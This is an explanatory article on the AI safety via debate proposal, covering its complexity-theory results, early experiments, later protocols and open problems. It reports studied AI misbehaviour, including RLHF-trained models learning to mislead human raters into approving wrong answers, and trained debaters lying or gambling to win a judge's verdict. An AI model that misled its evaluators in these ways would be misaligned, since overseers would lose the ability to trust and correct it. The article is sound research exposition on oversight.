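# AI safety via debate: the theory written before language models could debate, and what practice changed

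## What debate is meant to do, and the complexity theory it borrows

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer or check by themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their central claim was that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

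They backed the claim with a theorem from computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time, memory or outside help solving a problem requires. Most later theory of debate uses the same vocabulary, and much of it consists of new protocols, which are rules for who says what, in which order, and how the judge decides.

### Why a critic might help

Developers commonly train language models to do what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. When raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones, training rewards answers that merely look good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes (three to ten, for example) to check a model's answers to reading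 questions and programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Raters with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but any rater will run short of time on a hard enough task.

Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by whether people can perform them, only judge them, or do neither. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Few people could control a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can watch and say whether it landed. There are also tasks that people can neither perform nor judge, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives several reasons for this: people have biases, they lack knowledge (a malpractice case may need both medicine and law), and some problems, such as designing the best transit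 system, take more computation than a person can do. The article adds that a system could mislead people without intending to, because a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from what people call best.

A second AI system can help by pointing out the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large pull request, a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for review. One system writes the code, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it, and the second objects to one step, a call to a library function. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the production environment runs a different version. A person can look up the version number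 without reading the pull request.

There is some evidence that critics help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and people with access to these critiques found about 50% more flaws. But critiques can be wrong too. One summary in their samples used "principals" instead of "principles", and two of the five critiques suggested adding an "l" or an "a". Those errors are easy to see, but a false objection to step 400 of a proof is harder to spot, so the judge may need a second critic to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

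*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than writing one. Its experiments with people compared accuracy at similar effort and supported the hypothesis. In a chain of critiques, each responding to the one before, if each step is easier than the last, the chain ends at something the judge can check. In a debate, two opponents continue this chain for as long as needed.

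Saunders and colleagues also found that their models' ability to articulate flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to recognise flawed answers. They tried a crude two-step debate, with a trained model in place of the human who judges critiques. Using it to choose between an honest and a misleading summary never worked as well as asking a model directly whether a summary had flaws. They note that the model judging the critiques may simply have scored nitpicks too highly. Still, it is a bad sign for debate if a critic can tell that something is wrong but cannot say where. The obfuscated arguments problem is a more severe version of this, in which neither debater can locate the flaw.

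### Spring 2018: nobody to hold the debate

Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but this was not possible in 2018. They described unrestricted dialogue systems as "far from human performance" and added that even evaluating such systems was difficult. They were optimistic about training because programs had become very strong at Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2 by playing against themselves.

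Because language models could not yet debate, early work relied on theory, a small experiment in which programs argued over images of handwritten digits, and informal games between people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* turned these games into a research programme, with people playing the part of the machines. The article compares this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly plays the machine, except that in these debates everyone knows. It argues that researchers should not have to wait for better machine learning to study questions about human judges.

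Human debaters are an imperfect substitute for trained models. Irving and colleagues observed that people may tell the truth because they prefer to, so an experimenter has to assign one of them to lie. A person who plays a few dozen debates also doesn't search for winning tricks the way a training run does, so training could still produce tricks that nobody used in a human trial.

### Five classes of problems

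The theory models the judge as an algorithm with limited computing power and the debaters as powerful algorithms, then examines which questions the judge can settle using their arguments. The judge must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For a list of 100 names, comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while trying every subset takes 2^100 steps, about 10^30, which is more than any computer will finish.

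Complexity theorists group yes-or-no questions into classes by what it takes to answer them.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can all these logical conditions hold at once? A list of true and false values is the proof. |
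| MA | As NP, except that the checker may flip coins and occasionally err | Can someone fill the blanks in two long algebraic expressions so that they are always equal? The filling is the proof, and the checker plugs in random numbers. |
| PSPACE | Questions that an algorithm can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position, in Go with a turn limit? |
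| NEXP | Questions where every "yes" has a proof, perhaps exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Can tiles from this set cover a floor 2^n tiles wide, with all edges matching? The finished floor is the proof. |

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Most researchers believe P is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

A model that copies a person's answers learns to solve only what the person can solve, which corresponds to P. If the person instead checks answers that the model proposes, roughly as in RLHF, this extends to NP. A single round of criticism goes one step further, to the question of whether there is an answer to which, as Saunders and colleagues put it, nobody can raise a recognisable objection. Debates of polynomial length reach PSPACE under perfect play, by the 2018 theorem. *Scalable AI Safety via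 Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits cross-examination with extending this to NEXP. In cross-examination, one side questions a saved copy of the other that has not seen the later debate. MA becomes relevant once the judge may answer the same question differently on different days.

Irving and colleagues said these correspondences were only analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took from the theory the idea that a supervisor's weakness need not limit the system.

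### Human judgement as an oracle

In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that never makes a mistake. Nobody can write down such an algorithm for human judgement. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a query and returns yes or no in one step.

A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes instructions to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. These instructions are a program, and asking whether a given study has a "clear" flaw is a query to the oracle. The debaters can query the oracle too, but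 their queries are answered by the model's prediction of what a person would say. Only the judge's queries count as human labour, and the aim is to keep their number small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for the problems debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

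The black box is also why the theory uses two debaters rather than one. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any PSPACE question. But its proof rewrites the computation as algebra, which requires seeing inside it, and the theorem fails in general once the computation may consult a black box. A second debater gets around this, because if one debater misreports the black box's answer to a query, the other can point to that query and the judge can put it to the black box.

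The model treats the judge as an oracle whose answers all count as true, so it cannot represent a judge with a systematic bias. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may remove the biases of judges above some threshold of strength and amplify the biases of those below it, but presents this only as an intuition. Theorems about oracles cannot show which side of such a threshold people are on.

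### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want a debate protocol to be complete and sound. Completeness guarantees that a debater defending a correct answer can win, and soundness guarantees that an opponent can beat a debater defending a wrong one.

The 2023 paper defines both in terms of probabilities. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If "yes" is correct, an honest Alice must convince the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If "no" is correct and Bob is honest, Alice must convince the judge with probability at most s, whatever she tries. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is composite and must name two factors greater than 1. For 91 she names 7 and 13 and always wins, so c is 1. For 97 no pair passes the check, so she never wins and s is 0.

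A smaller gap is often enough, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If the right side has a two-thirds chance of winning each independent run, the majority verdict of 101 runs has less than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

A judge who rejects every claim is perfectly sound but useless, while a protocol that is complete but unsound can certify falsehoods. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate therefore treats one of its assumptions, which it needs only for completeness, as affecting the protocol's usefulness rather than its safety.

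### Optimal play, and what training finds

A debate is a zero-sum game because whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Under optimal play, each debater uses the best strategy available against the other. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely.

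A dominant strategy is stronger because it does at least as well as any alternative no matter what the opponent does. For example, if two players each pick a number from one to ten and the higher number wins, picking ten is dominant. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first, a follower sees the commitment and replies, and each does the best that this order allows. If the leader in rock-paper-scissors has to commit openly to a single move, the follower can always win, even though no single move beats all three.

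Two of the later protocols differ in whether Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that one fixed, honest procedure lets Bob beat any dishonest Alice with overwhelming probability. In the prover-estimator protocol, for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can limit her success on average, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. The proof constructs him by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which requires fixing her strategy first.

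These theorems all show which strategies exist, but training has to search for those strategies and may not find them. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters try to tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium. Separately, they hoped that self-play with gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of a network's parameters) would get close to such an equilibrium. The success of self-play in games supported this second hope, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play. Real debaters will also fall short of optimal play, and the PSPACE theorem does not cover debaters who are only close to it.

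Later work narrows the gap between debate theory and training a little. Li and colleagues argue that training towards a dominant strategy is more stable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible, since a dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, but their theorems are about the game and don't cover training. In the prover-estimator paper, the prover's average payoff should show whether training has succeeded, because a good enough estimator keeps that payoff below a known threshold unless the prover has sound arguments. This check depends on training having produced such an estimator, because a high payoff against a weak one proves little.

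The cases in order of date:

- 2018: Irving and colleagues propose the debate game and prove the PSPACE theorem.
- 2020: Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, report trials with human debaters, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the obfuscated arguments problem.
- 2023–24: Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limit the honest debater to polynomial computation, while other groups test debate on language models.
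- 2025: Prover-estimator debate replaces the hunt for the flaw with probabilities.
- 2026: Li and colleagues penalise fragile arguments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate as a training method, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human judges with AI ones.

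## The 2018 proposal: a debate game and its PSPACE theorem

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

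A human judge also needs instructions in ordinary language, and the paper suggests telling the judge to pick the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Neither debater has to defend a wrong answer, unlike in a school debating contest, where a coin toss may decide which side a team argues. If both debaters know the right answer, both can give it and compete over who supports it better. Developers need the debate only during training, and afterwards they can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

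The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible because a liar must keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also hoped that, if it holds, debaters would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. If debaters were less capable, developers would have a reason to skip debate.

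### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. This continues until one debater resigns because they can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind. The judge should not decide any earlier, because Bali looked obviously right after two statements and Alaska after three, each time because the judge had not thought of the next point.

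The debate leaves out many relevant facts, such as Bali's nicer beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. Alice also can't change her mind halfway. If she answers "Bali" with "wait, no, Hawaii", she loses because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, even though suggesting Hawaii would be helpful between friends. In training, this loss pushes Alice to open with Hawaii next time, since she can win only by starting with the best destination.

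The debaters' possible statements form a tree. With ten possible statements per turn and six turns, there are a million possible debates. The full justification for the right answer covers many branches of this tree, because the answer has to survive every objection. The judge sees only six statements, but that is enough if both debaters play perfectly. Bob then picks his strongest objection and Alice picks her best reply. If her answer survives that objection, it would also have survived the weaker ones.

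The same reasoning lets a beginner judge a move in Go. A beginner cannot tell alone whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is the best. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, the two can play to the end, and the beginner can count the score. The result of a game or debate means much less if the players are weak. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, Alice wins with Alaska and the judge has no way to notice the missing rebuttal.

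To keep debates short, the rules let a debater win by refuting any one of the opponent's points, whereas judges in competitive debating penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered. Letting one refutation decide the debate works less well for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where one piece can be shaky without making the conclusion wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other side had overstated it.

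### From a single check to PSPACE

The theorem's polynomial-time judge, H, reads the question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 for "yes", Alice's side, or 0 for "no", Bob's side.

With no debaters, the judge simply computes H(q). This covers the questions in P.

Next, let Alice make one statement x. She can win exactly when the judge accepts some x, written ∃x H(q, x) = 1. The problems that can be solved this way form the class NP, where x is the proof that the judge checks.

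Now let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice can win only if she has an x that holds up against every reply, that is, if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀ means "for every". One such question is whether a smaller circuit can do the same job as a given circuit. Alice presents a smaller circuit, Bob names an input on which he thinks the two differ, and the judge runs both circuits on that input. The judge couldn't try every input, since a circuit with 100 input wires has 2^100 of them. The questions that this kind of debate can settle form the complexity class Σ₂P.

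Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". In a mate-in-three chess puzzle, for example, there is a move for White such that for every reply by Black there is another move for White, and so on. Debates with a fixed number n of statements correspond to the class ΣₙP, and these classes together make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in polynomially many steps.

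The proof in the paper is two sentences long. It cites Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation for the result that a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" can express any PSPACE question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the reason in a footnote to their 2026 paper. A machine with s bits of memory can be in at most 2^s different states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will loop forever. So if it finishes, it finishes within 2^s steps.

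Alice claims that the machine, started on q, has reached "yes" after 2^s steps. She writes down its state at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, and they repeat this until, after s rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever middle state she invents, so Bob always has a false half to pick. If her claim is true, she can give the real middle state, and both halves are true. With 300 bits of memory, the computation could take about 10^90 steps, but the debate takes only 300 rounds.

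Debate also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm can play through all possible debates one at a time, storing only the current debate and the results so far at its branching points. This may take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory.

The link between debates and PSPACE predates the 2018 proposal. In *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine two candidates and a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of their debate. They show that, with the right format, the voter can still tell who won. According to Drucker's summary of their result in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-length debate in which the verifier inspects only a constant number of bits. Irving and colleagues added the idea of using such a game as a training signal, with a person as the verifier.

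The 2026 paper counts the judge's reading more strictly. Its judge may not flip coins, and every bit of the question that the judge reads also counts. To keep the count low, Alice carries out the judge's computation and writes down the value at every gate of the judging circuit. Bob points to one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob means, the value Alice gave for it and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates this takes log₂(m) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, whatever the complexity of the problem. Their formula gives so few only if the judging circuit has about as many gates as the question has bits. If the number of gates is the cube of the question's length, the judge still needs only 63 bits.

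### Counting primes up to 64

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving trick with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 64. The answer is 18, but Alice claims 19. In each round she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half in which her count is wrong.

| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
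| 2 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 4 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 5 | 1 in 49–50, 0 in 51–52 | 0 and 0 | 49–50 |
| 6 | 1 at 49, 0 at 50 | 0 and 0 | 49 |

After six halvings, Alice has to claim that 49 is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 7, and Alice loses. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the previous one. Alice could have moved the extra prime elsewhere but not removed it, because two correct counts never add up to a wrong total. If she had said 18 at the start and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

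A person can count the primes up to 64 without help. For the primes up to 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^50 steps, about a million billion. A debate about the same count needs 100 rounds, after which the judge checks one number.

The example also shows how much the theorem assumes. First, the judge must never make a mistake. Alice decides where the extra prime ends up, so if the judge wrongly takes even one number for a prime, such as 57 (which is 3 × 19), she can lie, steer the debate to that number and win every time.

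Second, the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true count in each half to pick the right one. If Alice always hides her error in one half and Bob guesses, he follows the error through all six rounds with probability 1/64. Over 100 rounds he has practically no chance. In the general proof, an honest Alice may have to know the state of a machine after 10^90 steps, which no computer could work out. This requirement is one reason later theorists moved away from PSPACE.

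### The link to amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, a training method that Christiano and colleagues had proposed. In amplification, a person splits a question too hard to answer directly into subquestions, the model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, so it can help with harder questions. Debate matches the definition of PSPACE as the problems that adversarial games of polynomial length can settle, and amplification matches an equivalent definition, the problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. Prime counting works either way, since a person could also ask the model for the count in each half and add the two. In amplification, a person or a model that imitates the person has to think of the important subquestion, while in debate the opponent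 looks for it in order to win. If the vacation question has 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can compare any two, a debate needs only two statements, because Bob can go straight to a better place. An amplification tree that compares places in pairs needs ten levels. Irving and colleagues note that this advantage disappears if developers also train the amplification system's questioner as an adversary.

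### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see the whole image and take turns revealing single pixels to a judge. The judge must identify the digit from those pixels alone. The hidden pixels represent what a strong AI system knows and a person does not.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, in advance to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They did not train it together with the debaters because that would have required knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

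Both debaters chose their moves without any training, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many continuations of a game and explores the promising ones more. The search ran 10,000 trials for each move and could consult the actual judge to see who would win. One debater always argued for the true digit, and the other always argued for a false one.

In the main version, the liar has to commit to a false digit before any pixels are revealed. The judge compares only its scores for the two digits. In one game, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. The honest player answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

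In the other version, the liar does not name a digit in advance. The judge picks the highest-scoring of the ten digits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. The table gives the honest player's win rate in both versions, with the rates for moving first and second in brackets.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Liar names a digit first | Liar names nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% (83.8%, 86.7%) | 59.7% (51.0%, 68.4%) |
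| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% (87.4%, 90.4%) | 74.4% (67.4%, 81.5%) |

Naming a digit helped because the honest player could show different pixels against each possible lie. When the liar names nothing, the same few pixels have to rule out all nine other digits at once. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, that left the judge barely better off than with random pixels. Giving the judge two options instead of ten was no advantage by itself, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and the honest player had to win all nine. For any fixed set of pixels, the true digit beats all nine others exactly when it has the highest score of the ten.

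They also averaged three games for each lie, because otherwise the liar would benefit from luck in a noisy search. Without this averaging, the honest player still won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. The rules probably contributed, because they didn't let players reveal black pixels. An honest player could otherwise have disproved an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

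The experiment supports the idea that evidence selected by two opponents can be much better than random evidence, even when one of them selects it to mislead. It is a much weaker test of debate as a training method, because nobody trained a debater. The debaters also could not show false pixels, whereas most statements in an ordinary-language debate can be lies. Irving and colleagues point out that debate needs some evidence that cannot be false, since arguing over whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

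### What pixels alone cannot settle

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. The world is a long list of features, and the debaters argue about the value of some function of them. Each debater reveals N features, and the judge updates a probability correctly on each one but ignores that the debaters chose them strategically. If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible.

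For example, suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, and they are. The judge initially thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off. With three moves, the honest debater shows three switches that are on, while the liar reveals irrelevant facts. Seven switches remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability that all ten are on at 1 in 128.

In another of their examples, the question is whether an odd number of switches are on. A single unknown switch leaves the judge at 50%. If the judge expects most switches to be off, each switch revealed to be on reverses the judge's confident answer, so whoever speaks last wins.

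The model works better when each feature is an independent piece of evidence. Both debaters then show their strongest evidence, and who goes first makes no difference. The judge can still reach the wrong answer if the debate ends when one side has more evidence left to show than the other. For example, the honest debater might have ten pieces of evidence that each favour the truth by 2 to 1, while the liar has three that each favour the lie by 4 to 1. All the evidence together favours the truth by 16 to 1, but after three moves each, the judge favours the lie by 8 to 1.

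Questions about switches are easy in the kind of debate the PSPACE theorem describes, because the debaters can make claims. If Alice claims all ten switches are on, Bob has to name one that is off. If she claims an odd number are on, she can state the number in each half and let Bob pick a half, as with the primes. Kovařík and Carey consider it critical to debate's success that debaters can make such high-level claims and are held to them. Naming a digit in advance is the simplest commitment of this kind, and it made a large difference in the MNIST game.

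"AI safety via debate" also suggests that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By this measure, too, the MNIST game is better when the liar has to commit to a digit. Moving second gave the honest player an advantage of about three percentage points with that commitment, and 14 to 17 points without it.

### Cat or dog

To run a debate with real claims, Irving and colleagues needed people, so they built a website where two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and a third person, the judge, does not. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show which part of the photograph they mean. Each may reveal one pixel per game, and that pixel is guaranteed to be genuine.

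In the proposal's example, Alice truthfully argues that an image shows a cat, and says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the image shows a dog, says the centre is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice reveals.

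The debaters can convey more than the one pixel each may reveal, because Alice can also state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he admits that she is right.

Staff at OpenAI played the game informally, and the honest player tended to win, but the paper reports no formal results from these games. In a May 2018 blog post, they said they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie. This makes the honest player's success harder to interpret, because it may partly reflect how slowly people make up consistent details, which a strong AI system might do much faster.

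## The problems the 2018 paper listed in advance

The games with pixels and photographs did not show whether debate would work on harder questions with debaters trained to argue. Irving and colleagues gave ten reasons to worry that it might not, and raised further problems when they discussed variations of the game. They stated most of these problems as open questions in ordinary language, but one, about simulations that involve chance, is precise enough to show that their protocol fails.

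### Judges who already believe the lie

If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, because a debate follows only one line of argument. People also tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, which is called belief bias. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds valid, but the same reasoning would prove that dogs, which also need water, are flowers.

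Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They suggested training judges, changing their instructions, using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. The psychology studies they cited gave limited guidance. Two found that time pressure affects belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and a third did not. Another found that strong negative emotions reduce this bias.

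*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that adding judges helps only if each of them is right more often than wrong. The majority of 11 independent judges is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Adding judges also helps less when they share a bias, because their judgments are then not independent.

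Researchers could test this worry without a talking model. Irving and colleagues proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then checking whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three. The 2019 article suggests hiring. In an earlier experiment, economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that otherwise identical ones got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. A debate experiment could measure whether judges still treat the names differently after a debater points out the bias. Researchers wouldn't need to know which applicant is best, because the judges' answers should not depend on the name.

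### Lemma 23.8

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, might argue about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge understands none of this, so the debaters continue until they disagree about a single inference.

In Irving and colleagues' example, both debaters accept that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. Bob concludes that there is only one free functor, and Alice disagrees. The judge can rule against her without knowing what a functor is, because the conclusion follows whatever the words mean. Alice also can't dispute an earlier statement in the proof instead, because she claimed that this was the *first*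 mistake and so accepted everything before it.

Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking logic that contains unfamiliar words, and whether a debater could slip in a step that looks valid but isn't. For instance, a debater could change a word's meaning between two premises, and a judge who does not know the word would have trouble noticing. The example also assumes that Alice can find the first mistake, which she cannot do in the obfuscated arguments problem.

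A debate may also be too long to follow even if every step is easy to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. In theory three is enough, just as an amateur can check a game of Go one move at a time and then count the score. They suspected that people would make more errors this way but offered no remedy. Both worries concern people, so researchers can test them with human debaters alone.

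Irving and colleagues were less sure what to do about reasoning that nobody can reduce to mechanical steps. When an argument depends on a method the judge does not know, a debater must first convince the judge that the method is sound. For example, someone who knows no statistics may never accept that a poll of 1,000 people can describe a whole country. They admitted that convincing the judge might be impossible.

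### Evidence from many sources

Many judgements depend on weighing a lot of evidence, but a debate narrows to a single point. The paper's remedy is for one debater to summarise all the evidence and for the other to challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, as when the number of primes in a range is found by adding the counts for its parts. It is unclear what happens when the pieces interact, for instance when doubts about a witness also cast doubt on a document she found.

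"AI safety via debate" also proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument is built from many weak ones. When Irving and colleagues published the paper, Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI alignment, pointed out a problem with this remedy on the online forum LessWrong. Suppose Alice honestly rates her confidence in 20 points, overrating about as many as she underrates. Bob can ignore the points she underrated and attack the one she overrated most, and he may well win even if her conclusion is right.

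Alice could defend herself by showing that she reasoned as well as her time allowed. But the judge would then need a theory of good reasoning under limited time, and nobody had one. A co-author replied that he was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix the problem. He suggested that in practice developers could train a model to predict how a debate about each subquestion would end.

Dai also objected that short debates favour answers with short defences. If two systems each write a program, they can easily argue about the programs' size and speed, but a good overall design takes longer to explain. Systems trained on short debates might therefore write small, fast programs with poor designs. Longer debates would avoid this, but a novel or a large program might need an impractical number of rounds. Irving accepted that the bias exists, though he said it could also be a bias towards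 "answers that we can be confident of". He was concerned with whether it would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones.

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who honestly answers "I don't know" and successfully defends that answer, even though it is less precise. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game under perfect play, and the debate is limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to settle. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice if Alice gave an answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob could not win by pointing this out.

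### Imperfect play and unstable training

The worries about training vary more in how easily researchers could study them early on.

| What might go wrong | What the paper offers | Could one test it before models could talk? |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters who play well, but not perfectly, mislead the judge on purpose | Adding randomness to the theory, to define and analyse near-perfect play | Only in part, because the result depends on how people judge |
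| Debaters forget how to expose lies | Training against a pool of earlier opponents | Yes, in simpler games |
| Each new statement reverses the judge's opinion, right to the end | A way to measure it: asking the judge's opinion after different statements | Yes, with human debaters |
| Speaking first or second gives an advantage | Simultaneous statements, two debates with the order swapped, or bonus points | Yes, and the MNIST game measured it |
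| A debater who is losing starts to gamble | Graded scores in place of a simple win or loss | Yes, in simpler games |
| Debate produces weaker systems than other training | Reasons for hope, but no remedy | Hardly, because it means comparing fully trained systems |

The paper describes the forgetting as a cycle. Both debaters learn to expose lies as they learn to be honest. Once neither lies, they lose this skill, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents can help because some of them still lie. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against such a pool, but later versions worked without one, so Irving and colleagues could not say whether debate would need it.

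"AI safety via debate" was vaguest about near-perfect play. It expressed the hope that debaters close to the optimum would still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". Dai asked Irving and colleagues what a realistic debate would look like if honesty wins, since both debaters would then give the same answer. Irving shared Dai's dissatisfaction. He replied that if both give the same true answer, the rest of the debate does not matter, so the important question is what happens when they are slightly off. He wondered whether agreement might attract debaters so strongly that both would repeat a slightly wrong answer.

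Gambling is a familiar problem in Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight that worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning. In a debate, a losing side might search for a subtle argument that turns out to be important, which would be useful, or it might try a lie. Graded scores would penalize gambles that make the average result worse, but judges would have to say how clearly someone won, and Irving and colleagues did not know how to ask people for such scores.

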